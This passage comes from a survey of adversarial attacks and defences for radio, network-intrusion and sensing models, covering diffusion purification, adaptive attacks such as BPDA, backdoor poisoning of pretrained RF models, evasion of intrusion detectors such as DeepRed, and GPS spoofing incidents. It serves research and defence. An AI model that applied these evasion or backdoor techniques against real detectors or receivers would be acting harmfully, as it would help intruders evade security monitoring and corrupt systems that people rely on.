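At t = 0.70, the cleaning caused nearly all the damage. At t = 0.85, relative accuracy gains over adversarial training were about 10% on clean signals and at least 21% under PGD. Training took 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 14.7.

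These attacks targeted only the classifier, which probably explains why AutoAttack, normally stronger than PGD, did less damage here. A little cleaning undoes DeepFool's minimal perturbations, much as rounding does in 8-bit models. The denoiser is a single network with no randomness, and an attacker familiar with it could run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. The experiments don't include that attack, so they provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

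*Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to protect a neural receiver. The model's gradients move the received signal towards values likely for legitimate signals, and the receiver combines several predictions. Across a range of attacks, the receiver made about a tenth as many bit errors as the comparison methods.

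The repeated corrections take time, and a receiver has little to spare. *DBLP* (2025) uses a shortened diffusion process to defend images faster, but still needs 0.2 seconds per image. A 5G time slot lasts at most a millisecond, so this delay would put a receiver at least 200 slots behind. Radio signals are smaller than images and may need less computation, but the gap is large.

*SecDiff* (2025) protects images sent by neural networks that compress and transmit them in one step, and reports low delay. It treats jammed frequencies as missing and fills them in. If an attacker has falsified the pilot signals, it alternates between estimating the channel and restoring the image, so it doesn't have to rely on them. The filled-in image can look plausible and still be wrong.

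### Rules that honest data obey

Some detectors look for inputs that break patterns found in clean data, as the consistency checks for LiDAR and motion sensors do. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power. Each modulation scheme has a typical range of ratios, and a channel that weakens the whole signal equally doesn't change the ratio.

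One study used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the ratios of clean and FGSM-perturbed signals. The test estimates how likely the observed difference would be if both sets came from the same source. With 50 signals in each set, this probability was below 0.001 for three modulation schemes but 0.24 for 16-QAM, so the test missed the attack there. With 200 signals in each set, the 16-QAM probability fell to 0.014. Small sets also caused false alarms: the test gave a probability of only 0.004 for two sets of 50 clean BPSK signals. Because the test needs many signals, it suits long recordings better than single inputs.

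A network-traffic detector can reject records whose totals and averages don't match. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) urges both defenders and attackers to account for such dependencies, and *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats any feature set that breaks TCP/IP rules as invalid. But this check only catches edited records. An attacker who sends real packets passes it, because the monitoring software computes all the statistics from the same packets.

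Looser, statistical relations can catch real traffic. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *XION*, learn from harmless traffic how to predict each feature from related ones, and score a new flow by

$$v_i = \frac{\lvert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rvert}{\sigma_i}$$

where x_i is the observed value of feature i, x̂_i the predicted value and σ_i the usual prediction error. If the model expects an average of 500 bytes, is usually off by 20 and observes 600, the score is 5. XION caught at least as many ordinary network attacks as a standard anomaly detector and ran up to seven times faster. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani exclude attackers who know the detector.

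Such attackers could aim for flows that look natural. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) start from a noisy version of a real flow record and use a diffusion model to restore it, nudging it slightly towards misclassification at each step. For two detectors, Artifact and MANDA, they measured the probability of giving an adversarial record a higher suspicion score than a clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On one dataset, switching from plain FGSM to the diffusion version lowered this probability from 0.999 to 0.502 for Artifact and from 0.918 to 0.758 for MANDA.

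Without a detector, the natural-looking diffusion attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 65.7%, while FGSM cut it to 16.4%. Filtering the records with MANDA raised accuracy under FGSM to 62.2% but lowered it to 46.8% under the diffusion attack, which MANDA couldn't recognise. MANDA also took 50 minutes to check 2,000 records. Kumar and colleagues altered feature records rather than packets, so it is unclear how many of these flows an attacker could send.

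### Attacking the classifier and its defence together

An adaptive attack optimises against the whole system. In general form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x+\delta)), y) - w\, s_r(x+\delta)\big]$$

within the usual limit on δ. Here f is the classifier, g_r the filter, s_r the detector's suspicion score and r the defence's random choices. The weight w sets how much the attacker values staying undetected.

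If the defence is random, a perturbation that works against one draw of r may fail on the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over several draws. This method, called expectation over transformation, is also used to make printed patches work from many angles.

Some filters, such as rounding, also block the gradient. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter were a smoother function. This is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If rounding turns 0.51 into 0.50, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.50 and uses it to adjust 0.51.

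This attack works against filters that change their input only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds it effective against blurring and JPEG compression but much less so against diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images. A diffusion defence may therefore withstand the attack only because the attack used a poor gradient, the same problem that made neural 5G receivers look robust.

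Better attacks on diffusion defences take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack processed 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Researchers therefore limit how much computation their tests use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used 20 PGD steps with eight random draws each, or 160 runs of the defence per recording, on 240 recordings. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) used 200 PGD steps on images.

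Some tests use attacks that are not adapted to the defence. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) explicitly assumes an "oblivious" attacker and describes its evaluation as a stress test in feature space.

### One defence that fell and two that held up better

In 2021, Sahay, Love and Brinton combined an adversarially trained modulation classifier with an autoencoder that flags signals it reconstructs badly. Their attacks targeted only the classifier. In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who knew both parts. The attacker used each PGD step to mislead the classifier if it was still right, or to reduce the reconstruction error if the classifier was wrong but the autoencoder still flagged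 the signal. Under this attack, the autoencoder-based detector's accuracy was only 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' defence combines neural rejection with adversarial training that uses smaller perturbations for signals near the decision boundary. They ran PGD through both the network and the SVM, and set both defences to reject 10% of clean signals. At a PNR of −10 dB, the new defence was about 30% more accurate than the rival's adversarially trained network and 12% more accurate than their earlier rejection system. Even without counting the benefit of rejection, its accuracy on clean signals was 75.5%, against 74.5% for the undefended classifier.

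However, the SVM may have weakened PGD, making the defence look more robust than it is. The SVM's scores flatten out far from the stored examples, so an attack that lands in the refusal region has little gradient to follow out of it. Testing with a gradient-free attack would help show how much of the robustness is real.

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong result against adaptive attacks on Wi-Fi sensing. Its detector, NoiFi, uses an autoencoder to separate the noise from the channel state information, then shuffles the noise five times. Shuffled ordinary noise is still ordinary noise, but shuffling an adversarial perturbation destroys the pattern that makes it work. NoiFi therefore detects attacks by measuring how far the original noise lies from the shuffled versions in the classifier's feature space. Each check takes about 10 milliseconds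 on a desktop GPU.

With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate below 1%, NoiFi detected 99% of white-box PGD attacks on a human-activity dataset, while MANDA detected none. NoiFi detected only 45% of FGSM attacks. An adaptive attacker tried to mislead the classifier and lower NoiFi's distance score at the same time, averaging over the shuffles. The attack succeeded less often as the attacker gave more weight to lowering the score, and NoiFi still detected nearly all the successful attacks.

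The attack left out the defence's autoencoder and computed the score from the perturbation itself, as if the autoencoder always separated it perfectly from the signal. An attacker might find a perturbation that the autoencoder mistakes for part of the signal, in which case the perturbation would never reach the shuffling stage. Shahriar and colleagues also excluded gradient-free attacks as too slow for live sensing, but an attacker could use them to compute a universal perturbation in advance.

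The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Each test used 100 perturbations, and the benign examples were mostly shuffled versions of them. Even with no false alarms in 100 benign inputs, the true rate could be as high as 3%. A sensor that classifies once a second would produce 864 false alarms a day at a 1% rate and about 2,600 at 3%.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- Results against an attacker who knows every part of the defence, with the number of steps and random draws.
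- Signs that the attack works properly. Success should approach 100% as the perturbation limit grows, and a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one.
- Accuracy on clean inputs, the false-alarm rate and the number of honest inputs behind it, plus the false alarms per attack caught at a realistic attack rate.
- Whether a refused input counts as a success for the defender.
- Where the perturbation entered: the model's numbers, a recording, real packets or a live transmission.
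- The delay per input, and the hardware used to measure it.

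## Deployment, incidents and standards

Some of the models that researchers attack are in everyday use. Wang and colleagues found sign recognition in rental cars. Machine learning is also an established part of network-security products. Netskope, a cloud-security company, describes using it to detect command-and-control traffic.

Learned radio components are much further from deployment. Shatov, Schieler and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* that machine learning has become mainstream in research on how radios send and receive signals, but that most practical implementations are at a very early stage. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, first studied machine learning for the 5G radio link in Release 18, which it finished in 2024. Release 19 continued with positioning and beam management, which chooses the direction in which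 an antenna transmits. The neural receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked perform neither task. The attacks on O-RAN apps took place on a testbed and in an emulator.

3GPP and the large equipment makers expect 6G to be the first generation designed around machine learning, and Nokia has formed a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia for this purpose. A shortage of good radio recordings is holding the work back. Spectrum monitoring, the usual setting for modulation classifiers, has received much less attention from standards bodies, and an IEEE group working on it appears to be on hold. However, armed forces and regulators could use such classifiers without a public standard, and might not announce it.

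### One pretrained model for many radio tasks

Most radio models do a single job, but developers pretrain a wireless foundation model once on large amounts of radio data and then adapt it to many jobs. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists channel state information and I/Q samples among the training data, and beam prediction, localisation and sensing among the tasks. In one common method, the developer hides part of each recording and the model learns to fill it in, so nobody has to label the data.

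The shared part of the model, the backbone f, turns an input x into a list of numbers called a representation. A small added network for each task computes its answer from that representation. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes the goal as good results on every task with a shared backbone and little adaptation. If the backbone stays the same for every task, a perturbation δ changes the representation by

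$$\Delta z = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$$

and every task that uses this input receives the same change.

Whether every task then fails depends on which parts of the representation each one uses. For example, if the representation is (2, 2), one task might check whether the first number is positive and another might check the second. A change of (−3, 0.1) breaks the first task but not the second. To break both, the attacker needs a change such as (−3, −3), which may require a stronger perturbation.

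*A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single backbone that serves communication, sensing, localisation and network optimisation. One perturbation could in principle affect several of these tasks at once, but no published experiment appears to have measured this on a wireless foundation model.

The closest radio experiment used a backdoor. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, consider an attacker who takes a clean pretrained model f, retrains it and republishes it as an improved version f′. The retraining minimises

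$$\sum_{x \in \text{clean}} \lVert f'(x) - f(x) \rVert^2 + \sum_{x \in \text{poisoned}} \lVert f'(x + t_j) - e_j \rVert^2$$

Here t_j is one of eight short noise patterns that act as triggers, and e_j is the representation the attacker has chosen for it. The first sum keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary signals almost unchanged. The second moves the representations of signals with a trigger towards the chosen ones, which a later classifier will probably assign to the wrong device. The attacker needs no data or labels from that classifier.

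Zhao and colleagues tested nine pretrained models on five Wi-Fi and LoRa datasets. Classifiers built on versions poisoned through retraining misidentified between 73% and 99% of signals containing a trigger. Some of these errors would have occurred without the trigger, since the least accurate classifier misidentified 44% of clean signals. But the triggers, which are noise patterns, lowered the accuracy of unpoisoned models by less than 6%, so the retraining caused most of the additional errors. Updating some of a model's layers on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor. All the classifiers were built to identify devices, so the results don't show that one trigger would also disrupt localisation or beam prediction.

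Evidence that an attack on one pretrained model can affect several tasks comes from sound and images. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), one backdoor in a pretrained audio model lowered accuracy on every task in a standard speech benchmark and reduced speech recognition to roughly guessing. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) tested evasion and found that perturbations computed on one pretrained image model transferred to models for four different tasks. Similar effects are plausible for radio, but a transmitted perturbation would also have to remain effective after the channel distorts it.

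A shared backbone can help defenders too. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) describes a way to make speech backbones more robust without knowing which tasks they will later be used for. The method raised accuracy under adaptive attacks by an average of 46.4 percentage points across 12 combinations of backbone and task.

### What attackers have done in the field

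The clearest record of attacks on radio inputs concerns satellite navigation. A receiver works out its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, while a spoofer transmits false ones. Neither attack requires the attacker or the receiver to use a machine-learning model. If a false signal arrives one microsecond later than the real one would, the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite by 300 metres.

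These attacks are common and increasing. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, the airline association IATA's incident database recorded 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Better reporting may account for part of the rise.

The total number of GPS interference incidents in civil aviation is uncertain. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures may count different things, but official records could also be missing many cases.

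GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, says in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that spoofing and jamming of aviation communications have delayed flights and put airport safety at risk in the United States. GAO also found that the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't monitor continuously for jamming, Ryan (2026) reports in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

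By contrast, there appears to be no public record of a real attacker using an optimised perturbation against a deployed radio, network-traffic, LiDAR or road-camera model. Lists of "real-world" cases can suggest otherwise. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that some were the work of academics without malicious intent. In one non-malicious exercise, described in PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a traffic detector on data similar to that of its production model and then evaded the detector it had trained.

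The missing incidents have three plausible explanations, and how much each one explains depends on the target. Two of them are that attackers may have little to gain and that easier methods may work. For example, someone can remove a stop sign to make cars miss it, or jam a radio link to disrupt it. These two explanations are probably enough for road signs and radio.

The third possible explanation for the lack of documented cases is that nobody notices the attacks. A successful optimised evasion of an intrusion detector looks like ordinary traffic. Even if investigators find the malware later, they can't tell from the packets whether an algorithm or a person chose the padding. Many victims may also be unprepared to look. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said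 they weren't equipped to protect their models. For network traffic, the lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks aren't happening than it is for cars.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers study the wrong attackers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

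They also argue that a model is only one part of a system. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Its verdict also comes after a delay, so an attacker may not learn which message triggered it.

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which ignores people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

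Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers use simple tactics, though they concede they can't yet prove that none compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to intrusion detection. Outsiders don't have a deployed model's gradients and normally can't query it, so the paper describes blind changes to traffic as the most practical attack. NetMasquerade is a partial counterexample because it learned from whether its probes got a reply.

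Attackers can benefit from gradient-based methods without computing gradients themselves, because a specialist can do the work once and build it into a tool. *DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a system for testing an organisation's defences. The system uses a surrogate model to imitate the target detector and a generative adversarial network to find feature changes that mislead the surrogate. It then makes those changes in real command-and-control traffic through padding and added packets. Some versions alter only one feature. According to Hajizadeh and colleagues, the attacker in the test did not know the detector's features, training data or design.

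DeepRed lowered detection rates by up to 20%, a modest effect. If a detector's chance of flagging a connection falls from 95% to 75%, and it judges each connection independently, an intruder who makes five connections has about a 0.1% chance of escaping detection on all of them. The true chance would be higher because real connections from one intruder resemble each other.

The agents that Domico and colleagues trained also do all their optimisation before the attack. They succeeded up to 64% of the time against one detector without access to the model or to traffic from the target network, but their average success rate was far lower, and the tests altered flow records. NetGuise showed that live connections are also harder to attack than recordings, because it had to shape each packet before the next was available.

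An optimised attack may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, as GCG does but without the gradient. Language models are also making specialist skill easier to obtain. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences against adversarial examples and 37% of those from real research.

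Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about most attackers so far, but their argument from cost implies that attackers will change their methods if automated evasion becomes cheaper than manual tricks.

### What standards require

Most security standards for these systems cover how an organisation manages risk, or who may access its software and data. Tekeste and colleagues note that such frameworks give no direct technical assurance that a model is robust.

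The main general documents are the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the baseline AI security requirements from the European standards body ETSI (TS 104 223), and the European Union's AI Act. For mobile networks, 3GPP has a 5G security specification (TS 33.501), and the O-RAN Alliance publishes a threat model. Carmakers use United Nations Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434.

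| Document | Legal force | Attacks on models | Physical or radio inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Classifies attacks and describes defences, but sets no test to pass | Covers physical attacks on image models; radio isn't among its data types |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary | Asks for threat modelling, records of data and models, testing and monitoring | No specific requirements |
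| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties that start in stages | Requires high-risk systems to have measures against poisoning and adversarial examples, where appropriate | Applies whatever the input |
| 3GPP TS 33.501 | Industry standard | Controls which network functions may obtain a learned model | Protects the data that radio signals carry, but not the waveform |
| O-RAN threat model | Industry guidance | Lists poisoned data, altered models and attacks through pretrained models | Concentrates on software and interfaces |
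| UN Regulation 155 | Binding for vehicle approval where countries apply it, including the EU | Requires risk assessment and testing, but no test with adversarial examples | Lists false satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, though carmakers use it to support approval | Sets out a process for managing cyber risk | Depends on the maker's own risk analysis |

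Of the binding documents in the table, only the AI Act names adversarial examples, and it largely leaves out two of the most widely deployed kinds of model, those in vehicles and those that detect intrusions. Vehicles fall mostly under separate legislation. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, which would usually keep intrusion detectors out of the high-risk category.

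The 3GPP rules protect the transmitted bits but not the radio waveform, so a neural receiver could meet every access rule and still lose data blocks to a weak jamming signal.
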